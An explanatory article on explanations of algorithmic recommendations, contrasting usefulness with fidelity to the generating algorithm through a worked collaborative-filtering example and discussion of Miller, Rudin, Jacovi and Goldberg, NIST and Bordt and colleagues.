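# Usefulness and fidelity in explanations of algorithmic recommendations

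## What it means to explain a recommendation

A recommender system is software that estimates how a person would respond to items they have not yet seen, such as films, books, news articles or products, and suggests the most promising ones. Many systems add a line of text or a picture to explain why the system recommended the item, or why it may suit the person. Those two questions can have different answers, and researchers disagree about which one designers should address.

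The problem goes back to expert systems, programs that reasoned from chains of rules and often explained their conclusions by just listing the rules they had applied. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) examined 217 studies and noted that non-experts often could not follow these lists, which in many cases helped only with debugging. They also saw no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably.

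### A prediction worked by hand

Collaborative filtering is a family of methods that recommend items to a person using preferences that other people have expressed. An early example, *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994), helped readers find worthwhile articles on the Usenet discussion boards. It relied on the rule of thumb that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. The software measured how closely each reader's past ratings matched everyone else's, and gave more weight to the opinions of those who matched best.

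In this invented example, Ana uses a film service with a five-point rating scale, and her average rating is 3.0. She has not seen film X, but two other viewers have. The service measures similarity of taste from −1 (opposite ratings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Viewer B has a similarity to Ana of 0.8 and rated X 1.5 points above B's own average. Viewer C has a similarity to Ana of 0.4 and rated X at C's own average.

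Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Trust your neighbors*, give the standard formula for this case:

predicted rating = Ana's average + (sum of similarity × deviation) / (sum of the sizes of the similarities)

A "deviation" is the other viewer's rating of X minus that viewer's average. Working with deviations corrects for the fact that some people rate generously and others harshly. Dividing by the total similarity turns the sum into a weighted mean. For Ana the result is:

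3.0 + (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 3.0 + 1.2 / 1.2 = 4.0

C's lukewarm rating adds nothing to the top of the fraction, but it still affects the prediction, which would be 4.5 without C. The calculation doesn't use genre, director or cast. In a toy example with five films, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues computed from ratings alone that people who like *The Matrix* also like *Die Hard* and hate *Wall-E*.

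### Three explanations of the same result

The service could tell Ana any of the following.

| What Ana reads | Basis in the calculation |
|---|---|
| "Your average is 3.0. B (similarity 0.8) rated X 1.5 above B's average, and C (similarity 0.4) rated it at C's average. Together that gives 4.0." | Complete |
| "Viewers with your taste rated it highly." | Partial: it fits B but not C |
| "It is a thriller and you like thrillers." | None |

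The generating algorithm is the procedure that produced the recommendation. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what made that algorithm give its output. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) calls this "faithfulness" and defines it as the degree to which the logic in the explanation resembles the logic of the algorithm. A simple way to check fidelity is to change one detail and recalculate the prediction. If the service relabels X as a comedy, Ana's prediction stays at 4.0. If B's rating of X drops to B's average, the prediction falls to 3.0. A faithful explanation would therefore cite B's rating and not the genre. Many formal measures of fidelity also rely on this kind of comparison.

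According to the survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), the sentence about viewers with Ana's taste is the usual explanation for this kind of algorithm. It is roughly faithful because it identifies the right sort of cause, but it leaves out the numbers and refers to more than one viewer, when only one of the two liked X more than usual.

Researchers also distinguish explanations by their purpose. A description reports how the algorithm reached its recommendation, while a justification gives reasons why the recommendation is good without claiming to report the algorithm's process. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) makes this distinction and opts for descriptions. The arithmetic is a description. The thriller sentence works as a justification if it is worded as "X is a thriller, and you have liked thrillers", which is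 only about the film and the viewer. Changing it to "We recommended X because it is a thriller" would make it a claim about the algorithm, and in Ana's case that claim would be false.

*J-RECS* (Park, Kan and colleagues, 2020) generates justifications of this sort after the fact for the output of any recommendation algorithm, using data such as purchase history and product attributes. *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) bases explanations on the tags that a community of users attaches to items. It estimates how well a tag describes the item and how the user feels about the tag. For Ana, that would mean estimating how much of a thriller X is and how much she enjoys thrillers.

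An explanation can be true without being faithful. If X is a thriller and Ana loves thrillers, as may be the case, the thriller sentence is true but still unfaithful. The sentence could also be false. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues describe a user who has watched only comedies and who matches another user on those comedies alone. The system may then recommend the second user's favourite from a quite different genre. If Ana was matched with B in this way, she might have no history with thrillers, and the sentence would be wrong about both her and the algorithm.

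Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Ana probably thinks about films in terms of genre, so the thriller sentence may convince her at once, while a calculation about two strangers may not. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues see the same weakness in methods that compare users, because the person receiving the recommendation does not know the other users. Methods that compare items do better because they can show Ana films she rated herself, which are both familiar to her and part of the calculation. How plausible a faithful explanation can be therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

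The gap tends to widen with more complex algorithms. One popular technique, matrix factorization, represents people and items by lists of numbers learned from the ratings. Such a model may in effect detect that someone likes films that are both funny and romantic, without containing a definition of either term. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) note that these systems usually remain a black box to the end user. Ana's prediction fits on one line, but a complete description of a large learned model would be useless to almost everyone who received it.

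### Perceived and actual usefulness

Suppose a researcher asks Ana how helpful the thriller sentence was and she gives it six out of seven. That score measures perceived usefulness, which is how helpful people say an explanation is. Actual usefulness is how much the explanation improves what they can do, such as choosing well, predicting what the system will do next, or contesting a decision. Measuring it requires a task with an outcome. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 publications on user studies, describe an earlier classification that separates the two, putting "explanation usefulness and satisfaction" in one category and the joint performance of person and system in another.

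Actual usefulness also varies with the task. If Ana only wants to know whether X suits her mood tonight, its genre may be the most helpful thing to tell her, and B's rating history would add little. But if she is tired of thrillers and wants the service to stop suggesting them, the thriller sentence could mislead her. If she takes it as a description of how the system works, she will give a few thrillers low ratings and expect the service to stop suggesting the rest. In this system, her low ratings affect recommendations only through her average and her similarity to other viewers, so the service may well keep suggesting thrillers. The vaguer sentence about viewers with her taste would have given her a better idea of what to expect.

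The difference between a helpful explanation and a faithful one matters more in a loan decision. An applicant who receives a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal may spend months changing the wrong thing, even though they might have called the explanation helpful when they received it.

### Why this rather than that

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the computer scientist Tim Miller draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why something happened rather than something else, often something they had expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation mentions only what made the difference between the two.

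Miller gives the example of the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

The same thing happens with Ana. Suppose she expected film Y at the top of her list, but B and C both rated Y at their averages, so her prediction for Y is 3.0. A short and fully faithful answer to "Why X rather than Y?" is that B liked X much more than usual and Y no more than usual. Ana's average, the two similarities and C's ratings are the same for both films, so the answer can omit them. If she asks why X got 4.0 rather than 4.5, the answer is C's rating, and B's high rating becomes background. The thriller sentence may not even work as a justification here, because if Y is a thriller too, Ana's fondness for thrillers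 gives her no reason to prefer X.

Miller argues that contrast makes explanation easier because the explainer needs to know only the differences between two cases, not every cause of one of them. The foil also shows which part of the system's behaviour puzzles the person, but people often leave it unstated. Designers could treat every "Why X?" as "Why X rather than not X?", but Lipton showed that answering this amounts to listing all the causes of X. Miller also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil and are about plain facts. In their view, people ask these questions out of curiosity about how a thing fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

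Recommendations add a complication, since a predicted rating is not yet a place on a list. Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, treat predicting a preference and producing the best ranked list as separate tasks, and point out that the list need not contain the items with the highest predictions. Ter Hoeve and colleagues show how much this matters with a small scoring rule for news articles:

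score = 0.2 × x₀ + 0.3 × x₁ + 0.5 × x₂

Here x₀ and x₁ range from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0.6 to 1. For the top article, x₂ contributes most to the score, but if x₂ falls to its minimum, the score is still 0.8 and the article stays first. If x₁ falls to its minimum, the score is 0.7 and the article drops below its nearest rival. So x₂ best explains the article's score, and x₁ best explains its rank. A faithful explanation of one would mislead a reader who wanted to know about the other. Ter Hoeve and colleagues still chose to show the main causes of an item's position rather than contrasts between articles, because comparing each item with all the others quickly produces clutter.

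### Finding causes and explaining them

Miller distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which is identifying what caused an event. In an explanation, someone selects from those causes and conveys them to another person, the explainee, until that person knows enough to understand. Extracting a chain of causes from a system and displaying it is therefore attribution but, in Miller's view, not necessarily explanation. He thinks much research on explainable AI has stopped at attribution, which is often the easier part because the causes are already in the model.

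Ana's arithmetic is a complete attribution. To turn it into an explanation, someone has to work out what she is asking, pick out B or C accordingly, and put the answer in words she can use. Each of these steps can be faithful to how the algorithm made the recommendation. Choosing one real cause out of several differs from offering a reason that was never a cause, and an argument for the first does not automatically support the second. Miller separates the two by tying explanation to causes and using "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system made it.

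Other theories of explanation are looser. Rosenfeld and Richardson summarize the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining is communication meant to give the recipient the knowledge they asked for. They apply it to a neural network that scores how alike two pictures are. Hardly anyone can follow how the network arrives at its score, but a person who is shown both pictures can check the score for mistakes. On this view, that can be enough of an explanation, even though the person learns nothing about the network.

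### Where the positions part

Three positions follow from these distinctions:

- Usefulness is the standard, so a good explanation is one that serves the explainee, whether or not it describes the generating algorithm.
- Fidelity is the standard, so an explanation of a recommendation has to reflect what actually produced it.
- Designers may simplify as far as the explainee needs, provided that what they keep stays tied to the algorithm.

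Supporters of usefulness and supporters of fidelity disagree partly about what people value in an explanation and partly about what helps them. Experiments can address both questions, but the answers may differ because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

They also disagree about whose purposes an explanation should serve. Miller observes that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it may have different goals. A designer who wants to win a user's trust may care more about a convincing explanation than about the true cause. Nunes and Jannach likewise note that explanations can help people decide better or persuade them towards one particular choice. Ekstrand and colleagues name higher sales as a significant motive for companies to adopt recommender systems. Ana wants a film she will enjoy, but the company behind the service may mainly want her to start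 watching.

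## The case for judging explanations by usefulness

Miller bases the case for usefulness on research into how people explain things to each other. He thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, so he surveyed more than 250 social science publications to give them a better starting point. The survey first circulated in 2017 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019.

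Miller's survey lends support to the thesis that the exact algorithm behind a recommendation is often a poor basis for explaining it. The thesis is a reconstruction from passages in several sections. Miller comes closest to stating it in section 2.6.4, where he says that finding the cause of a decision "by using the algorithm that generated the answer" is "non-trivial".

### From a question to a selected answer

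The argument starts from Miller's definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question (section 2.1.3). A why-question assumes some fact, for example that the service put film X at the top of Ana's list. An accurate statement can still fail as an explanation because it answers a different question from the one asked.

He illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. A user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The user asks how it found eight legs, and it highlights the ones it counted. The user then asks how it learned that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". When the user objects that an octopus can have eight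 legs too, the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. The four answers concern the classification, the leg counter, the training and the program's purpose, so a printout of the classification rule would have answered only one of the questions.

The next premise, from section 1.2 of Miller's paper, is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at picking one or two causes to serve as the explanation. Miller later cites the psychologist Denis Hilton, who mapped a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long but contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, and people mention just a handful. In section 5.3.5 Miller warns that including the less relevant parts of a causal chain may dilute the parts that matter to the question. If Ana asks why X beat Y, most of the numbers in her calculation would distract her in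 this way.

Miller distinguishes displaying causes from explaining them (section 2.6.1). He thinks better charts would not remove this distinction, because designers of most AI models cannot reasonably expect a lay user to interpret a causal chain in any form. He considers the objection that AI models are more abstract than events in the world, so their causal chains are often shorter and a good picture might make them manageable. He replies that length is only part of the problem, since people seem to think about explanations in terms of contrasts. Even Ana's one-line calculation falls short by that standard, because it mentions X and leaves out Y.

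### Usefulness and probability

Miller reports that people judge explanations more by their usefulness and relevance than by how probable they are (sections 4.5.2 and 4.6.6). The position takes its name from this premise. Likely causes are part of a good explanation, but they "do not strongly correlate with explanations that people find useful". He says simplicity, generality and agreement with what a person already believes matter at least as much.

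In *Explainable AI*, a talk to fellow researchers, Miller (2020) gave the example of a patient with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Three separate causes could each account for one symptom: the patient has stopped exercising (80% likely), has mononucleosis (50%) and has a stomach virus (50%). Pregnancy would account for all three symptoms but is only 15% likely. If the separate causes are independent, the probability that all three are present is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the three-part explanation is likelier than pregnancy. Pregnancy still seems the better explanation to many people, and the experiments Miller cites in his survey found a similar preference for a single simple cause.

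The example does not fully apply to recommendations, because a doctor has to guess at causes, while designers can inspect a recommender system's calculation. Miller notes in section 4.1 that an agent explaining its own decision is certain of the causes. A preference for simple guesses over probable ones is therefore a weak reason to leave out a cause that designers can look up.

Miller also argues in section 4.5.2 that statistics alone make unsatisfying explanations. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most students got about 50%. The familiar line "Customers who bought this also bought X" seems open to the same objection. Other customers' purchases do not explain why X is a good film, but they may explain why the system recommended it. Miller draws a similar distinction with a bag that contains only red balls. The contents of the bag do not explain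 why any particular ball is red, since somebody must have painted it, but they do explain why a person who reached into the bag drew a red one.

### The model of self

In section 2.6.4, Miller concludes that a system should have a second model of its own decision making, a "model of self", used only for explanation. For the arthropod program, this would be an abstract record of when the program detected certain properties and when it assigned certain categories. The part of the system that produces explanations could then reason over that record instead of the classifier. The model of self "may be only an approximation" of the original. Miller recommends one even for algorithms that experts find readable, such as decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple tests. In section 5.3.3, he adds that the system also needs a model of the person receiving the explanation, covering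 at least what it has already explained to them and ideally what they know and believe.

For Ana's service, a model of self might contain three entries: a viewer with very similar taste liked X much more than usual, a viewer with somewhat similar taste was lukewarm about it, and neither viewer felt strongly about Y. These entries are only part of the full calculation, but comparing them is enough to answer "Why X rather than Y?"

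Another designer could build a model that stores the genre of every film Ana has rated and produces the sentence about thrillers. This model would also be simple and convenient for explaining, and it might agree with the service's recommendations most of the time, but none of its contents would come from the calculation. Miller's description of a record of what the program detected and decided fits the first design much better. But he does not say how close the approximation has to be.

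Rosenfeld and Richardson define terms for what a model of self gives up. They call an explanation transparent only if the user can readily understand its logic and the algorithm uses that same logic. If a separate tool or model explains a decision, the system has elements of interpretability but lacks transparency. They define justification as an account that need not have any connection to the algorithm. A model of self can fall anywhere between transparency and justification, so adopting one does not determine how faithful its explanations will be.

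### How people judge, and how they ought to

Miller's premises can support three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- People do judge explanations by how useful and relevant they are.
- People ought to judge explanations that way, so that a good explanation is one that serves the explainee.
- Designers should draw explanations from a separate model made for the purpose.

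His reports on how people select causes (1.2) and evaluate explanations (4.5.2 and 4.6.6) support the claim about how people do judge explanations. These are findings about behaviour, so new experiments could overturn them. The definition of an explanation as an answer (2.1.3) bears on how people ought to judge explanations, because it states what an explanation has to achieve. The distinction between displaying causes and explaining them (2.6.1) also bears on how people ought to judge. The point that causes are difficult to get out of an algorithm (2.6.4) is an argument about design.

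An argument from what people do to what they ought to do needs a further premise. Miller says that people select causes "in a biased manner", and a bias may need correcting. If a patient prefers a neat diagnosis to a more likely one, the doctor may do better to explain the probabilities than to adopt the patient's standard.

The survey contains two candidates for the missing premise. In section 2.2, Miller describes learning as the primary function of explanation and cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to predict and control what happens. If explanations are for learning, prediction and control, it makes sense to judge them by how well they help people do these things. But this standard measures actual usefulness, so fidelity matters again, because Ana will struggle to predict or steer the service with a false idea of how it works.

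In the survey's introduction, Miller links the renewed interest in explanation to evidence that people are slow to adopt AI systems they do not trust. This suggests a different aim, which is to get people to use a system. Perceived usefulness may be enough for that, and a convincing explanation could achieve it whether or not it is faithful. So what "useful" means depends on which premise fills the gap.

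A second gap is that most of the research in the survey is about how people explain things to each other, not how machines explain things to people. To bridge it, Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kinds of explanation from them. This is plausible for a robot that moves around a room, but less obvious for a line of text under a recommended film.

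The claim about design is partly independent of the other two. An engineer who cared only about fidelity might still want a model of self, because a large learned model is hard to question directly. Someone who agrees with everything Miller reports about people might not need a model of self for a simple algorithm. For example, the short answer to Ana's question about X and Y came straight from the formula.

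### Truth as a minimum

Miller limits his own argument. In section 1.1 he describes explainable AI as an agent "revealing underlying causes" of its own or another agent's decisions. In section 4.5.2 he says a good explanation must be true, but that truth alone does not make an explanation good.

Miller's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. One could explain the explosion by pointing to faulty seals or to the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen is a known cause, and Miller treats the seals as only a likely one, but the seals are the better explanation. Listeners take the oxygen for granted because it is present at every launch, whereas most shuttles do not have faulty seals. Relevance outweighs certainty in this case, but both candidates are real or likely causes, so the example supports choosing among causes and not citing something that played no part.

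At the start of section 4, Miller quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson on the causes of a death in a road accident. A physician might cite multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Hanson argues that these explanations are equally true, but that the context makes some of them more relevant.

In a footnote to section 4.5.2, Miller loosens the limit considerably by using "truth condition" for facts that are either true or "considered likely by the explainee". If Ana assumes that film services recommend by genre, she would consider it likely that the service recommended X because it is a thriller, and this explanation would meet the condition even though it is false.

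Other passages bring usefulness and fidelity back together. In section 5.1.1 Miller endorses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which include not saying things you believe to be false. Designers who know that the algorithm ignores genre would break this rule if they said a recommendation was based on genre, whatever Ana believes. Miller also repeats the advice that Kulesza and colleagues drew from their work on song recommendations, which begins with being sound. The survey as a whole therefore suggests that explanations should start from the causes of a recommendation and mention the ones that are useful.

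### When persuasion comes first

In section 2.2 of his paper, Miller notes that explanations can persuade as well as inform. If the goal is to make a person trust a system, he writes, persuading them that a decision is correct could sometimes be "more important than actually transferring the true cause". He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the goal is to get the person to act in some positive way.

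On a mild reading, the explainer picks a possible cause that is less certain but more convincing than others, as in the Challenger example. This could describe a doctor or a system explaining someone else's behaviour, but not a system explaining its own recommendation, because Miller says the causes are known with certainty in that case. A "less likely" explanation would then be one that the system's designers have reason to think false.

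Perhaps Miller means justification here, since "persuasion that a decision is the correct one" is close to his definition of it. A service that tells Ana "X is a thriller, and you have liked thrillers" may persuade her without saying anything false. Read this way, the passage is consistent with the rest of the survey, but it is not about explanation in his sense, which requires causes.

Taken literally, the passage allows a system to give a false cause to win trust. That conflicts with Miller's definition of explainable AI and with Grice's rule, and only the loose wording of the footnote would permit it. Miller hedges the passage with "could" and "may", and he presents it as an observation about goals rather than advice to designers. He also acknowledges that in such a case the explainer wants trust while the explainee wants to understand the decision.

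This last remark matters most for the position as a whole. The argument for usefulness rests on answering the question the explainee asked. An explanation chosen to persuade is useful to the explainer and may or may not help anyone else. The persuasion passage therefore cannot extend the argument, because it changes whose purposes count. Choosing explanations to persuade may also be poor strategy. In section 5.3.4, Miller points out that people know explanations are meant to build trust, and that those who already doubt a system's decisions may see its explanations as biased too.

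### A bookshop, a job application and two aircraft

The survey contains little about recommendations. *Explainable artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2019), a chapter for general readers, includes an example based on a colleague's experience. A customer buys a book by Daniel Dennett in a local shop and pays by credit card. At home, a large online retailer recommends the same book, and the customer suspects that the card company has been selling data. Miller imagines a link that reassures the customer by explaining that the customer recently looked at *The Book of Why*, and that people who bought that book also bought Dennett's.

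He concedes that this may not be "the real reason", since the retailer might have too many copies of Dennett's book and want to get rid of them. Still, he thinks the explanation should lead many people to rule out the credit card theory. He concludes that explanations can be useful even when little is at stake, and that they need not be as good as explanations of more serious decisions.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the explanation counts as evidence against the credit card theory only if it reports what actually produced the recommendation. If the retailer would show the same text regardless of the cause, a customer would learn nothing from it about where the data came from. They may feel relieved, and they may be right to, but the explanation would give them no grounds for it. Without fidelity, the explanation would still seem useful but would not be, at least for someone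 whose question was about privacy. A customer who only wanted to know whether the book was worth reading would lose much less.

Miller's higher-stakes examples all depend on fidelity. A company in the chapter tests a program that ranks job applications. The staff use one tool to find which details influenced a ranking most and another to find which changes would reverse it. They discover that the program ranked an applicant lower for listing gymnastics as a hobby and for having led a Women in Tech society. The application would have made the shortlist if it had listed chess instead of gymnastics and left out the volunteering. The company rejects the program. A plausible explanation based on grades and experience would have hidden the bias. Miller calls a decision explainable if someone can understand why the system made it and how to change the inputs to get a different answer. An explanation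 must be fairly faithful to meet that definition.

Miller also shows how selecting causes for an explanation can go wrong. In his example, an air traffic controller is alerted that two aircraft, at 14,200 and 14,550 metres, will soon enter the same region. The explanation gives their vertical separation as 350 metres. The controller knows this is just above the minimum and dismisses the alert. Ninety seconds later, a second alert puts the separation at 230 metres, because the lower aircraft is climbing. The first explanation had omitted the climb for brevity. Miller admits that no real system would leave out such an important fact, but he thinks the danger is general because people tend to ignore factors they cannot see. An explanation that cites only genuine causes can therefore still mislead, and designers need a way to tell which omissions are safe.

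### Experts who design for themselves

At the end of the chapter, Miller says that his examples rest on "a guess of what I think would be useful" rather than on a serious study of users, although he had earlier criticised the whole field for guessing. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that most AI researchers build explanatory systems for themselves rather than for the people who will use them. They borrow the phrase "inmates running the asylum" from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed poorly designed software on programmers making the design decisions. On this view, experts are poor judges of what a lay person needs to hear because they understand the algorithm best.

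To gather some evidence, they looked at the 23 publications on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Other researchers in the field had suggested all the entries. They excluded one because it surveyed explanation research in cognitive science, the kind of work they wanted others to read. They judged 17 of the remaining 22 to be on topic. They checked whether each of these drew on research into how people explain things, and whether its evaluation used data from studies of human behaviour.

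| What Miller and colleagues checked | On topic (17) | Off topic (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited no social science research on explanation | 11 | 4 |
| Cited such research without building an algorithm on it | 4 | 0 |
| Built an algorithm on such research | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear, because they could not find a cited article | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluation used data from human behavioural studies | 4 | 1 |
| Evaluation did not use such data | 10 | 4 |
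| Evaluation not applicable (reviews and position papers) | 3 | 0 |

Only four of the 14 on-topic papers that had something to evaluate used data about people. Miller and colleagues describe the scan as illustrative and far from comprehensive, although they say it matches their wider reading. It shows that researchers on this list seldom consulted the social sciences or tested their work on people. Miller and colleagues did not examine whether the resulting explanations failed lay users. A low score also did not always mean that researchers had ignored their audience. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed a well-known method for explaining classifiers, scored zero for citing social science, but they had worked out what people wanted from explanations through their own series of experiments.

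The paper calls for more testing on people, though not in every publication, and a supporter of fidelity could agree to that. Which explanations did best would depend on what the tests measured. In his 2020 talk, Miller described a study in which 120 people received different kinds of explanation, or none, for the behaviour of AI agents playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The researchers measured whether participants could predict what an agent would do, how they rated the explanations, and how much they trusted the agent. An explanation could get high ratings and increase trust without helping people predict the agent's behaviour.

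## The case for fidelity to the algorithm

An explanation that raises trust in a system without helping people predict it can leave them confident and wrong. Supporters of fidelity treat this as the main danger. They argue that anyone who claims to explain why an algorithm produced a result must report what the algorithm did, and that clarity or reassurance cannot make up for getting that wrong. They are mostly concerned with decisions about loans, bail and medical treatment, where a false reason can do someone serious harm.

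### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Developers often explain a black box with a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the strictest position, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such explanations "must be wrong".

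Rudin argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the black box, so people could use the surrogate and throw the black box away. If they still need the black box, the surrogate must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of them. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

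A surrogate that agrees more closely with the original model could still explain it wrongly, because two models can reach the same results from different information. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data sets she has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant might then read that the model predicts an arrest because they are black, although the model never used race.

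Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race.

A model that explained Ana's film recommendations by genre would have the same flaw. Rudin would call its output a summary of trends in the predictions, not an explanation of them.

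Explanations can also be accurate but give too little detail to help. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a neural network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither shows why the network would choose one label over the other.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. One of hers predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes data-entry errors more likely. Rudin estimates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more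 than half of the forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share of forms with an error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ for 130 entries, or about 73%.

Rudin admits that readable models take more computation and more knowledge of the field to build, and that a company may struggle to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

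Her argument works against surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but it does not cover incomplete explanations that are still accurate. For example, the short answer to Ana's question about films X and Y omits most of the calculation, but everything in it is true.

Rudin also limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models. Her claim that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of convictions. A recommender system that learns from millions of ratings often has no such features, and a poor film recommendation does little harm. Her case for readable models is therefore much stronger for loan decisions than for film recommendations.

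### Why convincing people is not evidence of fidelity

When developers keep a black-box model, someone has to judge whether its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people's reactions to explanations are the wrong evidence of faithfulness. Some systems learn to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. Their explanations tend to be plausible, but nothing in this training ties them to how the model reached its decision.

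Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with fidelity. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible one here, because the judge won't question it as they would an obviously bad one.

They also argue that nobody can assess fidelity by judging whether an explanation seems right. People who need the explanation don't know how the model works, so they can only compare it with their own idea of how the model should work.

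Actual usefulness is a better test than plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg deny that it measures fidelity. They imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, so they reject those answers and make better decisions. The highlighting helps them even though it has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

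The unfaithful explanation in this example improves decisions, which supporters of usefulness could welcome. But it works only if the highlighting component can already detect which answers are wrong, and a plain warning would then serve the same purpose without misleading anyone. The benefit is also limited to one task, since a developer who used the highlights to repair the system would be studying random words.

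Later research has kept these standards separate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility (in effect, actual usefulness) as three distinct dimensions of quality.

Jacovi and Goldberg are less demanding than Rudin, or at least more cautious, on two points. They warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers once put attention mechanisms in this category because these parts of a neural network assign visible weights to the words in a text, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation is an approximation that loses information. They want researchers to measure degrees of fidelity and work out how much is enough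 for a given use, but researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the standards in a similar way. For NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should meet four principles:

- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
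- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect why the system produced an output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** it operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy the first two principles with clear but false explanations, which is why they include the third. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. For example, a bank could accurately explain a bad decision.

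The principles can conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most people, and a short, clear one may leave a lot out. Phillips and colleagues allow the level of detail to vary with the audience, and compare this to a neuroscience professor describing the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a friend. Their position differs greatly from Rudin's, but even the professor's simplest description still has to be about the real finding.

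### When the explainer has something to lose

The professor and the friend both want the friend to understand. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context. Engineers looking for faults in their own model are also in one, and so, to a degree, are doctors working with a company that makes diagnostic software. In an adversarial context, the two sides want different things. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has reason to give an explanation that is hard to challenge.

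This matters more if, as Bordt and colleagues argue, decisions by complicated models generally have no single correct explanation that an outsider could look up. There is no unique way to divide responsibility for an output among dozens of interacting inputs, so each explanation method relies on its own assumptions. The explainer chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and, for some methods, the people with whom the applicant is compared, and each choice can change the explanation.

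Several experiments with standard data sets illustrate the point:

- Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one person's result from one income-prediction model, and got four markedly different accounts of which features mattered.
- In a data set of German credit applicants with 20 features, they looked for counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. A common type of black-box model gave more than 100 for each person.
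- They then compared two credit models that had made the same decision about a typical applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for the other.

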